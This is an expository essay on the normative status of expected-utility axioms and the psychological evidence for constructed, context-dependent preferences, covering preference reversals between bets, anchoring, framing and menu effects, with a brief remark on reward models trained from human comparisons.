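# Constructed and Context-Dependent Preferences and the Normative Use of Expected-Utility Axioms

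## What do the expected-utility axioms require, and how are they used as norms?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. In this theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944, when they derived this rule from a few conditions on preferences, called axioms. Economists use the axioms to model how people choose, and many economists and philosophers also regard them as requirements of rationality.

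Since the early 1970s, psychologists have gathered evidence that people often have no settled ranking of options until asked for one. They form a preference while answering, and the question's wording and format influence the result. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. They raise the question of whether conditions on a consistent ranking can serve as norms for agents who may not have one.

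### Preferences and lotteries

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take preferring option A to option B to mean judging A more desirable or more worth choosing. The basic relation is weak preference, A ≽ B, which means that the agent regards A as at least as good as B. Strict preference, A ≻ B, holds when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A. Indifference, A ∼ B, holds when both A ≽ B and B ≽ A. An agent who has no view on how two options compare is therefore not indifferent between them, because indifference is a judgement that they are equally good.

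A lottery is an option that gives stated outcomes, called prizes, with stated probabilities. The expression pA + (1 − p)B stands for the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A prize can itself be a lottery, and a sure outcome is a lottery with a single prize. Most risky actions can be described as lotteries. Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, gives the example of Amy, who is deciding whether to approach a stray dog to return it to its owner. She thinks she has a 0.6 chance of succeeding, a 0.3 chance that the dog runs away and a 0.1 chance that it bites her first, so approaching the dog is a lottery with three prizes.

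Some economists instead identify preference with choice. Paul Samuelson developed this approach, revealed preference theory, from 1938 onwards to free economics of unobservable mental states. If a preference is just an actual choice, it makes no sense to ask whether the preference existed before the choice. Hausman argues that this notion of preference is too thin for economists to work with. Romeo, for example, would rather elope with Juliet, but he takes poison because he believes she is dead, so his choice reveals his preference only to someone who knows what he believes. Investors prefer higher returns, but they cannot choose returns directly. These are good reasons to treat preferences as judgements that help explain choices.

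### The four axioms

The axioms are conditions on the relation ≽ over a set of lotteries.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers. For all A, B and C, and every probability p above zero, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
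- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that its probability ceases to matter. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p for which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B.

Completeness is easy to accept for similar options, such as investment portfolios, but harder to accept when someone must compare making two more people literate with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Many theorists therefore hold that rationality does not require an agent to have a view on every pair of options, only that the agent could fill in the missing comparisons without violating the other axioms.

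The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity as part of the meaning of "better than", just as it is part of the meaning of "taller than", so preferences must be transitive if they are judgements about which option is better. Another defence is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent with cyclic preferences, that together leave the agent with a sure loss.

The case for independence rests on the fact that only one of a lottery's outcomes will occur. Suppose two lotteries depend on the same coin toss and pay the same prize on tails, but the first pays a better prize on heads. The agent can do no worse with the first lottery and may do better, and the size of the shared prize seems irrelevant. Independence is still the most disputed of the four axioms, largely because of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people violate it and do not seem foolish for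 doing so.

Continuity implies that a person would accept a small enough chance of death in return for ten dollars. Many people deny this when they first hear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and so already accept a small chance of death for that amount.

### The representation theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms with the rule of maximising expected utility. Take a finite set of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that for any lotteries L and M:

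L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities that L gives to the outcomes. Małecka (2019), in *The normative decision theory in economics*, points out that the original formulation of the axioms did not include independence, which Samuelson, Jacob Marschak and John Nash each proposed a few years later.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how a utility number comes out of a preference. A traveller likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. An interviewer offers her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and varies p until she is indifferent. Suppose this happens at p = 3/4. The interviewer may pick any two numbers for the end points, as long as Cardiff gets the higher one, so let u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff)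 = 1. Options between which she is indifferent have equal expected utility, and therefore:

u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4

If the interviewer had started with 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, the same answer would have given Bangkok 3/4 × 5 + 1/4 × 1 = 4. Both scales represent the traveller's preferences equally well, and each number on the second is four times the number on the first, plus one. The axioms fix u only up to scale and origin. If u represents the preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Ratios of differences do not depend on the scale, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both of the traveller's scales.

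Since the zero and the unit are arbitrary, the theorem gives no way to compare one person's utility with another's. Two travellers who give the same answers have the same utility function, even if one longs to go to Cardiff and the other thinks it only the least bad option. Utility is an index of where an option stands in a traveller's ranking, not a quantity she seeks. Hausman therefore warns against explaining her choice of Cardiff by its higher utility, which is higher only because she prefers Cardiff.

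The theorem also doesn't specify where the ranking came from. It applies equally to preferences the traveller has held for years and to ones she made up during the interview. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), quotes Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler's comparison of three views of values, all of which are compatible with the theorem. Values might already exist, like body temperature, and people read them with some error. People might know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. Or people might commonly construct their values when asked about them, which is the view Slovic thinks the evidence favours.

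In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases where the probabilities are not given. His options are acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. He derived a utility function and a unique set of probabilities representing the agent's beliefs from preferences over acts that satisfy his axioms. His counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, the preference between them should not depend on what those outcomes are. Richard Jeffrey's *The Sure Thing Principle* quotes Savage's example of a businessman who considers buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy without knowing which. Savage's axioms together imply that the agent's preferences over the resulting lotteries satisfy independence,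 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) explains.

### Assumptions hidden in the notation

The axioms constrain a preference relation between options, written A ≽ B. A theorist who writes the relation this way has already assumed that the preference depends only on A and B. This involves at least three assumptions that are not among the four axioms.

Description invariance is the rule that equivalent descriptions of the same options yield the same ranking. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), observe that theorists find this rule so basic that they build it into how they characterise options instead of stating it as a testable axiom. A patient who hears that 90 of 100 people survive an operation has the same information as one who hears that 10 of 100 die. If patients rank surgery against another treatment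 differently depending on which statement they hear, no single relation between the treatments can represent their preferences. Theorists usually make a similar assumption about lotteries within lotteries. They count two coin tosses that must both land heads for a prize as the same option as a single one-in-four chance of that prize, so they cannot represent the preference of someone who favours the two tosses because they enjoy the second one.

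Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking for a preference yield the same ranking. A person who chooses one bet over another should also put the higher price on it, but in the experiments on preference reversals, many people put the higher price on the bet they rejected. In a research report, Tversky described the finding that choice depends on the method of asking as perhaps the major observation that calls for a constructive approach.

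Menu independence is the rule that adding or removing a third option does not change the ranking of two others. A diner who prefers fish to steak when these are the only dishes should not prefer steak to fish when chicken is also available.

These rules allow some changes of mind. Someone who wants coffee at breakfast and beer on a hot afternoon violates none of them, because "coffee at breakfast" and "coffee on a hot afternoon" are different options. The theory applies to options whose description includes everything that matters to the agent, but how much context a description may include is disputed.

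Hausman lists a further implicit assumption, that preferences are "given", meaning known and fixed before the person chooses. Constructed preferences contradict this assumption. He regards it as a way of limiting the theory's subject matter, since deliberating over what one prefers is not irrational. He is more critical of the claim that real people's preferences are independent of context and framing, which he calls "scarcely tenable even as an extreme idealization".

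Evidence that preferences are constructed bears on the invariance rules before it bears on the axioms, as the traveller's case shows. Suppose the interviewer asks her what chance of Cardiff would make the lottery exactly as good as Bangkok, and she says 75%. The next day the interviewer offers her a series of choices between Bangkok and lotteries with rising chances of Cardiff, and she switches to the lottery at 60%. On the 0-to-1 scale, Bangkok now has a utility of 0.75 by the first method and 0.6 by the second. A lottery with a 70% chance of Cardiff is therefore worse than Bangkok by the first method and better by the second. Yet each set of answers may satisfy all four axioms, in which case the theorem supplies a utility function for each set, and the conflict is between the two functions. An experimenter who combines the two sets of answers to show that her preferences are intransitive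 must first assume that both sets express the same preference relation.

Tversky and Kahneman rank the principles behind expected-utility theory by their normative appeal. Independence, in the broader form they call cancellation, ranks lowest because many theorists have rejected it. Transitivity is open to question. Dominance, the rule that one should choose an option that is better in some state and at least as good in every other, seems essential, and so does invariance. When experiments contradicted independence, several theorists proposed weaker theories without it, and others gave up transitivity, but they kept invariance. Failures of invariance are therefore as much a problem for most of the rival theories as for expected utility. They are also harder to defend as reasonable, since hardly anyone wants to argue that a choice of treatment should change with the wording. Tversky and Kahneman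 conclude that no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate.

### Descriptive, normative and prescriptive uses

The same axiom can appear in descriptive, normative and prescriptive claims. A descriptive theory describes and explains the choices people make. A normative theory sets out the preferences an ideally rational agent would have. Prescriptive work seeks methods to help real people, who have limited time and attention, decide better. For transitivity, the descriptive claim is that people's preferences do not form cycles, and the normative claim is that a rational agent's would not. A prescriptive recommendation might be that house buyers rank the candidates in writing and check the ranking for cycles before making an offer.

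Prescriptive advice can depart from the normative theory without contradicting it. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people without a ready-made ranking of their options may do well to use simpler strategies that save effort, even though these will sometimes lead them to an inferior option.

Economists have not always distinguished these uses. According to Małecka, the status of expected-utility theory was ambiguous almost from the start, and the normative reading became more prominent over time. Samuelson opposed the theory as a description of behaviour but came to find the independence axiom compelling as a norm. Wade Hands, a historian of economics, has suggested that economists may have turned to the normative reading partly to save the theory after experiments contradicted its predictions. Other historians reply that the debate began before 1952, when Maurice Allais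 presented his paradox at a conference in Paris. Even if Hands is right about economists' motives, that does not settle whether the axioms are good norms.

### Three normative roles

One normative use of the axioms is to advise people. Savage thought that the sure-thing principle could guide people's decisions under uncertainty. An adviser can also use the axioms constructively, by measuring a client's utilities with simple lotteries, as in the case of the traveller, and then calculating which option is best in a decision too complicated to judge directly. On the constructive understanding in Shafer's *Savage Revisited* (1986), such a calculation is an argument by analogy, which compares the client's problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and in some cases other arguments are more convincing. The recommendation also depends on the client's answers about the simple lotteries,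 so if she would have given 60% instead of 75% under another format, it may depend on the format too.

Welfare economists use the axioms as conditions of measurement. Hausman describes their aim as helping people move up their own preference rankings, so a policy that replaces x with y benefits a person who prefers y. This requires a ranking in which "up" has a definite direction. Completeness and transitivity are enough for many purposes, since much economic theory uses only the order of the options. Independence and continuity apply when the policy involves risk. The economist is not asking anyone to behave differently, and a person whose choices vary with the wording of a question may be doing nothing wrong. But the economist must still decide which of those choices shows what is better for that person.

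The axioms can also serve as a standard for AI systems. Designers may want an artificial agent's own choices to satisfy the axioms. They may also rely on the axioms implicitly when they train a system on human judgements. A common method is to ask people to compare pairs of outputs and then fit a reward model to their answers. The model gives each output a single numerical score, so its ranking is complete and transitive even if the people's comparisons were not. Arguments about people may not carry over to machines. Hausman limits his account to human economic agents and allows that one may want to make different claims about the preferences of groups, animals or machines.

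### Why violations do not refute a norm

An experiment in which most people break an axiom refutes the claim that people obey it, but does not by itself refute the claim that they should. Hausman expects that experimenters could find intransitive preferences in anyone, given a long and complicated enough series of choices. He compares these violations of transitivity to mistakes in long sums, which nobody takes to show that the rules of addition are wrong.

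Allais complained that if defenders of the theory use this reply without limit, and count every contrary choice as irrational, no evidence can ever count against the theory. He asked for a notion of rationality that does not presuppose expected utility, and proposed a minimal one that requires consistent ends, means suited to those ends, and not choosing a lottery that is worse at every level of outcome. These requirements do not imply the independence axiom. The philosopher Francesco Guala describes the later revisions of the theory as "normative falsification" by such standards. Małecka objects that falsification means testing a theory against data, whereas Allais and his successors were judging it against an idea of rationality that they already held. Her objection seems right, but it does not weaken Allais's point that critics and defenders both need a standard from outside the theory.

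Małecka argues that a definition of rational preference settles only what it is to be rational, so defenders of the axioms as norms need a further argument for why anyone ought to be rational in that sense. Money-pump arguments are one attempt to provide this, since they point to a benefit of having transitive preferences.

A critic who argues from constructed preferences also needs a further premise, which depends on how the axioms are used. If they are used as advice, the critic could argue that people who understand an axiom and see that they have violated it still have no good reason to change their preferences. Relevant evidence would include how people judge the violation on reflection and how much worse off it makes them by their own standards.

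The comparison with arithmetic is weaker for welfare. A sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone works it out, but if a person had no preference before being asked, there may be no earlier answer to correct the new one against. Two conflicting answers can still be faulty as a pair, just as two contradictory statements cannot both be true even when nobody knows which is false. But the welfare economist has to know which answer to use, and the critic would assume that nothing in the person's preferences determines this.

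People's violations of the axioms are weak evidence about how an AI system's own choices should be structured. A critic would need to show that an agent that satisfied the axioms would behave badly, or that an agent could violate them without loss. When the system learns from human comparisons, the critic's argument depends instead on the premise that those comparisons do not reflect the single ranking that the training method infers from them.

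## What is the evidence that people construct preferences when they choose?

Much of the evidence comes from tests of procedure invariance, in which people express a preference between the same two options in more than one way. Psychologists have often used simple bets in these tests because they can state the prizes and probabilities exactly and play the bets for real money.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

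Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, started from their earlier finding that probabilities have the most influence on people's choices between bets, while amounts of money have the most influence on the prices people set. They predicted that for some pairs of bets, people would choose one and put a higher price on the other. Each pair combined a "P bet", with a high probability of a modest win, and a "$ bet", with a lower probability of a larger win. One pair was:

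- P bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average.
- $ bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose a bet from each pair, without playing for money. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the P bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet and pricing the P bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Indifference does not explain the reversals, because students who chose the P bet reported preferences of about the same strength whether or not they later reversed. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), the average rating was 3.10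 when they reversed and 3.06 when they did not.

In the second experiment, students stated the highest price they would pay for each bet, and reversals became less frequent. Expected-utility theory allows some reversals of this kind. A buyer who pays $3 and wins $16 gains only $13, and may rank the bets differently because of the reduced gains. The theory allows no such exception for selling prices, which produced the most reversals.

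In the third experiment, 14 students had good reason to answer carefully. They played the bets on a roulette wheel and could win up to $8. They made each choice and named each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final round. Six still priced the $ bet higher every time they had chosen the P bet, and five did so some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino. According to Slovic, for one pair of bets, 87% of the participants who chose the P bet asked a higher price for the $ bet.

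### Intransitive preferences or conflicting methods?

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings as applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible criticisms and artefacts, including that participants might behave peculiarly because the experimenters were psychologists. They strengthened the incentives, let participants say that they were indifferent, and checked whether people were inflating their prices out of a habit of bargaining, but the reversals persisted. Other economists who raised the payoffs or put the money on a desk in front of the participant also found substantial numbers of reversals, though one study found a somewhat lower rate than Grether and Plott had.

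A reversal can arise in two ways. Suppose that someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but prices the P bet at $3 and the $ bet at $7. If each price is the sum she regards as exactly as good as the bet, as procedure invariance requires, her preferences form a cycle:

$3 ∼ P bet ≻ $ bet ∼ $7 ≻ $3

Either her preferences violate transitivity, or they are transitive but at least one price differs from the sum she would accept in a direct choice between the money and the bet.

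Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations in 1990 by adding a sum of money, X, to each pair of bets. Participants chose between the two bets, priced both, and also chose between X and each bet. The analysis covered the reversals in which X lay between the two prices. In the example, X might be $3.50. Judging by her prices, the participant should take $3.50 over the P bet and the $ bet over $3.50. Her actual choices show where the conflict lies:

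| X or the P bet? | X or the $ bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| X | $ bet | Intransitive: she prefers P to $, $ to X, and X to P |
| X | X | She overpriced the $ bet |
| P bet | $ bet | She underpriced the P bet |
| P bet | X | She overpriced the $ bet and underpriced the P bet |

Participants reversed their preferences at the usual rate of 40 to 50%. Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the $ bet accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. "Overpricing" means only that the price is too high to fit the choices and, as Slovic notes, does not imply that the choices express the person's true preference.

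Some economists suspected that the pricing procedure produced the reversals. Usually, the participant names a selling price for a bet and then receives a random offer. She sells at the offer if it is at least as high as her price, and otherwise she plays the bet. Since her price affects whether she sells but not how much she receives, she does best to name what the bet is worth to her. However, this procedure is itself a lottery over offers and bets, and someone who violates independence may do better by naming another price. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, point out that the 1990 experiment avoids this problem. Tversky and his colleagues used the prices only to determine which of two bets the participant would play, and the reversals still appeared. Violations of independence therefore cannot explain all of them.

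### Why choices and prices diverge

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the overpricing to how people set prices. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts with the amount she could win, then adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A P bet needs only a small adjustment because the win is almost certain, while a $ bet needs a large one. When she chooses between the two bets, she has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature.

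Their second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The difference between the two possible losses correlated strongly (0.82) with how many students chose the P bet, but did not affect the prices of the two bets differently. The ratio between the two possible wins correlated with how many students priced the $ bet higher (0.55), but not with their choices (−0.03). One student in the third experiment said he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points he could win when bidding.

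Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky proposed a more general principle, that people give a feature more weight when it is compatible with the form of the answer. Someone asked for a price in dollars focuses more on prizes in dollars. When the researchers replaced the money prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Another study, which recorded how long people looked at each piece of information, found that those who reversed had spent more of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing. The effect also occurs without risk. In the 1990 experiments, 74% of participants chose $1,600 in eighteen months over $2,500 in five years, yet 75% put a higher price on the later payment.

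A similar conflict appears even when nobody sets a price on a bet, so compatibility with money cannot be the whole explanation. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life saved. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. The researchers concluded that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they match them, perhaps because "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to give for a choice.

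### Arbitrary anchors and orderly prices

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that even an irrelevant number could change what people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. The students knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase.

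Students with higher numbers offered more for every product. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the lowest numbers offered $16 on average, and the fifth with the highest offered $56. However, more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know which product in each pair they valued more without knowing how much either was worth to them.

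The later experiments used an unpleasant noise, which has no familiar market price. In one, 132 participants first heard a 30-second sample, so they knew what they were pricing. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others considered 50 cents, and a third group saw no figure. Over nine trials, the 50-cent group asked for an average of 60 cents to listen, and the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises. The average price rose from 28 cents for 10 seconds to 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. Someone who saw only this rise could easily conclude, wrongly, that the prices came from a stable underlying value.

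The first price also affected later answers. In another experiment, all participants considered the amounts 10, 50 and 90 cents, each paired with a different noise. Half saw the amounts in ascending order and half in descending order. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three amounts, but those who had started with 90 cents still asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for those who had started with 10. Ariely and colleagues conclude that people treat an early, partly arbitrary answer as a precedent and keep later answers consistent with it.

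These figures probably overstate the usual effect of an arbitrary number. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found that numerical judgements made after high and low anchors differ by 0.825 standard deviations on average, and that the effect remains large after corrections for publication bias. But the effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number, such as the digits of a social security number. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, likewise found weaker effects for anchors that were less informative about the answer. The keyboard experiment is therefore weaker evidence of constructed preferences than the reversals between bets, which have persisted despite many more attempts to remove them.

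### Framing and menus

A framing effect is a change in preference caused by describing the same options in different but equivalent terms. Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 article on framing describes an experiment on the treatment of lung cancer. One group of respondents read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 are alive after five. Of 100 people who have radiation therapy, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 are alive after five. A second group read the same outcomes stated as numbers of deaths. Radiation was favoured by 18% of the first group and 44% of the second. Experienced doctors were as susceptible to the effect as patients.

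The menu can have a similar influence. Marketing researchers distinguish two effects:

- The attraction effect occurs when adding an option that is clearly worse than one existing option, but not clearly worse than another, makes people more likely to choose the first. Suppose that a shop sells a light laptop with a short battery life and a heavy one with a long battery life. It then adds a third, which is as heavy as the second but has a somewhat shorter battery life. Few people buy the new laptop, but more people buy the heavy one with the long battery life.
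- The compromise effect occurs when an option becomes more popular because a new option turns it into the middle of the range. A shop that sells a cheap and a mid-priced camera may sell more of the mid-priced one after it adds an expensive model.

Suppose a store sells a light laptop and a heavy one, then adds a third. If every customer had a fixed ranking of the laptops, the third could take sales from the first two but could not increase the share of customers who buy either one. If the heavy laptop's share rises, some customers prefer it to the light one only when the third is available, which violates menu independence.

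A preference can also depend on whether people see the options together or separately. Ariely and colleagues cite a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had been convicted of drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately preferred the first, probably because they could not tell whether 1,000 jobs was a lot. People who saw them side by side preferred the second.

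### Slovic's explanation

Slovic traces these results to the strategies people use when they construct a preference. Depending on the task, they may adjust from a starting point, rely on the most important attribute or ignore the features that the options share. Preferences change because different methods and descriptions bring different reasons to mind.

He applies this to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, like those about jobs, homes or surgery, so it is consistent with most people knowing whether they like coffee. One of his early experiments shows how a preference can appear where none existed before. Participants first adjusted pairs of options, such as two baseball players with different batting averages and home-run totals, until they considered them equally good. When they later had to choose between the matched options, they tended to take the one that was better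 on the more important attribute instead of choosing at random.

Three other explanations assume that people have stable preferences. People might make random errors when they report their preferences, different methods of measuring preferences might distort the answers, or people might need experience to find out what they prefer.

### Random error

Anyone who answers two questions about the same bets may slip on one of them. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether this could account for their results. They assumed that the chance of truly preferring the P bet, p, was the same in both tasks, and that participants reported the opposite of their true preference with one fixed probability when choosing and another when pricing. The participants' answers fell into four combinations:

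| Answers | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet, priced the P bet higher | 8.5% | 26.1% | 25.0% |
| Chose the P bet, priced the $ bet higher | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| Chose the $ bet, priced the P bet higher | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Chose the $ bet, priced the $ bet higher | 45.9% | 34.1% | 38.1% |

Solving the model's equations for the first experiment gives p(1 − p) = 0.295. No probability satisfies this, because p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, reached when p is one half. The other experiments also gave impossible values. If p is one half, which brings p(1 − p) as close as possible to the required value, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common whatever the error rates, but in the first experiment one kind was almost fourteen times as common as the other.

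An individual's answers can also be too consistent to look like slips. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen a P bet over a $ bet all three times he was offered the pair. He had also priced each bet three times, asking 400 points for the P bet every time and 500, 650 and 550 points for the $ bet.

More recent models of error are harder to reject. Collins and James fitted one by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy to the answers of 60 participants. It assumes that a person has a stable utility function but sometimes chooses the option with the lower utility, and that the same kind of error makes the prices she names vary at random. When prices were in money, participants chose the P bet and priced the $ bet higher in 45% of cases, and made the opposite reversal in 3%. The model predicted 21% and 20%. Its predicted total of 41% is roughly right, since the observed total was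 48%, but it cannot explain why nearly all the reversals go in one direction.

Collins and James also asked for valuations in probabilities instead of money. A participant started with a sum of money and named the lowest chance of winning a prize for which she would give up the money. Standard reversals then fell to 17% and the opposite kind rose to 10%, fairly close to the model's 23% and 10%. Random error may therefore explain many of the reversals that remain when people answer in probabilities, but it does not explain the excess when they answer in money.

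### One set of values, several ways of answering

A person might have a stable utility for each bet and lose accuracy only when translating it into dollars. The results with probabilities fit this idea, since they show that the units of the answer matter. But a translation that only stretched or compressed the scale could not produce reversals, because the bet with the higher utility would still receive the higher price. The translation has to depend on features of the bet, such as the size of its top prize, as well as its utility. Psychologists have proposed a model of this kind, in which people map a bet's value onto the response scale differently from one method to another. Slovic accepts that the model can accommodate reversals but objects that it does not predict the variety of compatibility effects that other studies have found.

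There is some evidence that people have stable values even when the prices they state are unstable. After one of the noise experiments, Ariely and colleagues asked participants to rank the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. People with high social security numbers had demanded much more money to hear the noise than people with low numbers ($5.76 on average, compared with $3.55), but they did not rank it as more annoying.

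Attitudes to risk look less stable. Collins and James estimated each participant's risk aversion under each method. The estimates from different methods did not correlate, although estimates of how erratically each participant answered did. If a single utility function produced all the answers, someone who was unusually cautious under one method should also tend to be cautious under another. Since each method yields a different utility function, it is difficult to say, at least for bets, what the stable one would be.

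### Discovering preferences through experience

Plott, whose own experiments had failed to remove the reversals, later proposed that people have stable preferences but must discover them. On this view, people answer unfamiliar questions impulsively at first, and learn what they want through practice, feedback and real consequences. Experiments with inexperienced participants would then record the choices people make before they have finished learning.

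Market experiments offer some support. In 1986 Marc Knez and Vernon Smith let participants trade bets and still observed preference reversals. But Slovic reports that Chu and Chu in 1990 and James Cox and Grether in 1994 eliminated the reversals in markets that combined repetition and feedback with harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can evidently learn to bring their prices into line with their choices.

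People who learn to give consistent answers may not be discovering preferences they already had. A participant who loses money whenever her answers conflict has a reason to make them agree, whether or not the result matches an earlier preference. Collins and James found that agreement between methods is also a poor sign of good judgement. Their participants reversed their preferences less often when they answered in probabilities than in money, but they more often made the mistake of valuing a bet above one with the same prize and better odds.

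The noise experiments test Plott's view more directly, because participants heard the noise repeatedly and had real money at stake. If experience revealed an underlying value, the groups with high and low anchors should have moved towards each other over the nine trials, but they did not. Ariely and colleagues then ran auctions in groups of six to eight, in which the participants who asked for the least money heard the noise and received payment. Bids became more similar within groups, but groups that had seen a high anchor did not converge with those that had seen a low one. The average payment for a noise was 59 cents after a high anchor and 8 cents after a low one. Participants seem to have learned what others in their group were asking for, and those others had seen the same arbitrary number.

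A defender of Plott could reply that 25 minutes is a short time to learn, and the weak effects of random anchors in later research also support his view. He may well be right about things people buy every week. His view is less helpful for choices like the one between surgery and radiation, which most patients face at most once.

### Three claims about constructed preferences

The idea of constructed preferences combines three claims: that people do not store their preferences in advance, that preferences vary with context, and that they are inconsistent. The first claim does not imply the second, nor does the second imply the third.

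A person could construct a preference each time she chooses and still always reach the same result, if she works from values that never change. Someone who has never memorised the product of 17 and 24 can likewise work it out and get 408 each time. A person with a stored preference could also give varying answers because she reports it badly. The claim that preferences are not stored therefore needs evidence about how people reach their answers. The students' descriptions of their reasoning, the records of what people looked at, and the influence of the first noise price on later ones all provide some indirect evidence. This evidence is stronger for prices than for simple rankings, which stayed the same when the anchors changed.

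The evidence that preferences vary with context is much stronger. People ranked the same bets differently when the method of eliciting their preferences changed, and the same cancer treatments differently when the wording changed. The attraction and compromise effects show that preferences between two options can also change with what else is on the menu.

To show that someone is inconsistent, an experimenter must find two answers from her that cannot both be right and rule out that the change of context gave her a good reason to change her mind. The reversals with selling prices come closest to meeting this standard, because the same people ranked the same bets in opposite orders. Framing experiments that give each version to a separate group do not show that any individual is inconsistent, although a difference of 26 percentage points implies that many respondents would have answered differently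 if they had read the other version. In the noise experiments, context changed the general level of people's prices, but each person's prices remained orderly. Ariely and colleagues observe that someone who remembered all her past choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, even if her first choice had been arbitrary.

The reversals are only weak evidence against transitivity, since nine in ten of those in the 1990 experiment were transitive. Completeness is harder to test, because people who are made to choose will give an answer even if they have no preference. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a buyer may begin with only a range of acceptable prices for a bottle of wine, say from $5 to $30. She would buy below $5 and refuse above $30, but her existing preferences don't determine what she does in between, and an arbitrary number can influence her decision.

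## Is a preference that depends on context always inconsistent?

People who construct their preferences can still be consistent, just as people who work out 7(8 + 9) get 119 whether they add or multiply first. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, add that no norm of rationality requires a person to already have a utility for every possible object. Consistency is in question only when a person's preference changes with the context.

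There are two main ways to defend such a change. The context may give her information about the options, so her preferences change because her beliefs have changed. Or the context may be part of the outcome, so she is no longer choosing between the same two options.

### Frames and defaults as signals

The invariance rules and menu independence assume that people learn nothing relevant from the context, but in many experiments they could. Participants often choose between products they have never seen, sometimes with attributes that the experimenter invented, so the wording or the other options may be their best clue to what is good.

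McKenzie and colleagues argue that preferences in such cases should meet a standard they call dynamic coherence, which allows preferences to change with context when reasonable beliefs also change, and in a way that matches the change in beliefs. An experimenter can test for this by measuring how context changes people's beliefs and how those beliefs change their preferences. If these two effects together account for the effect of context on choice, the preferences are dynamically coherent.

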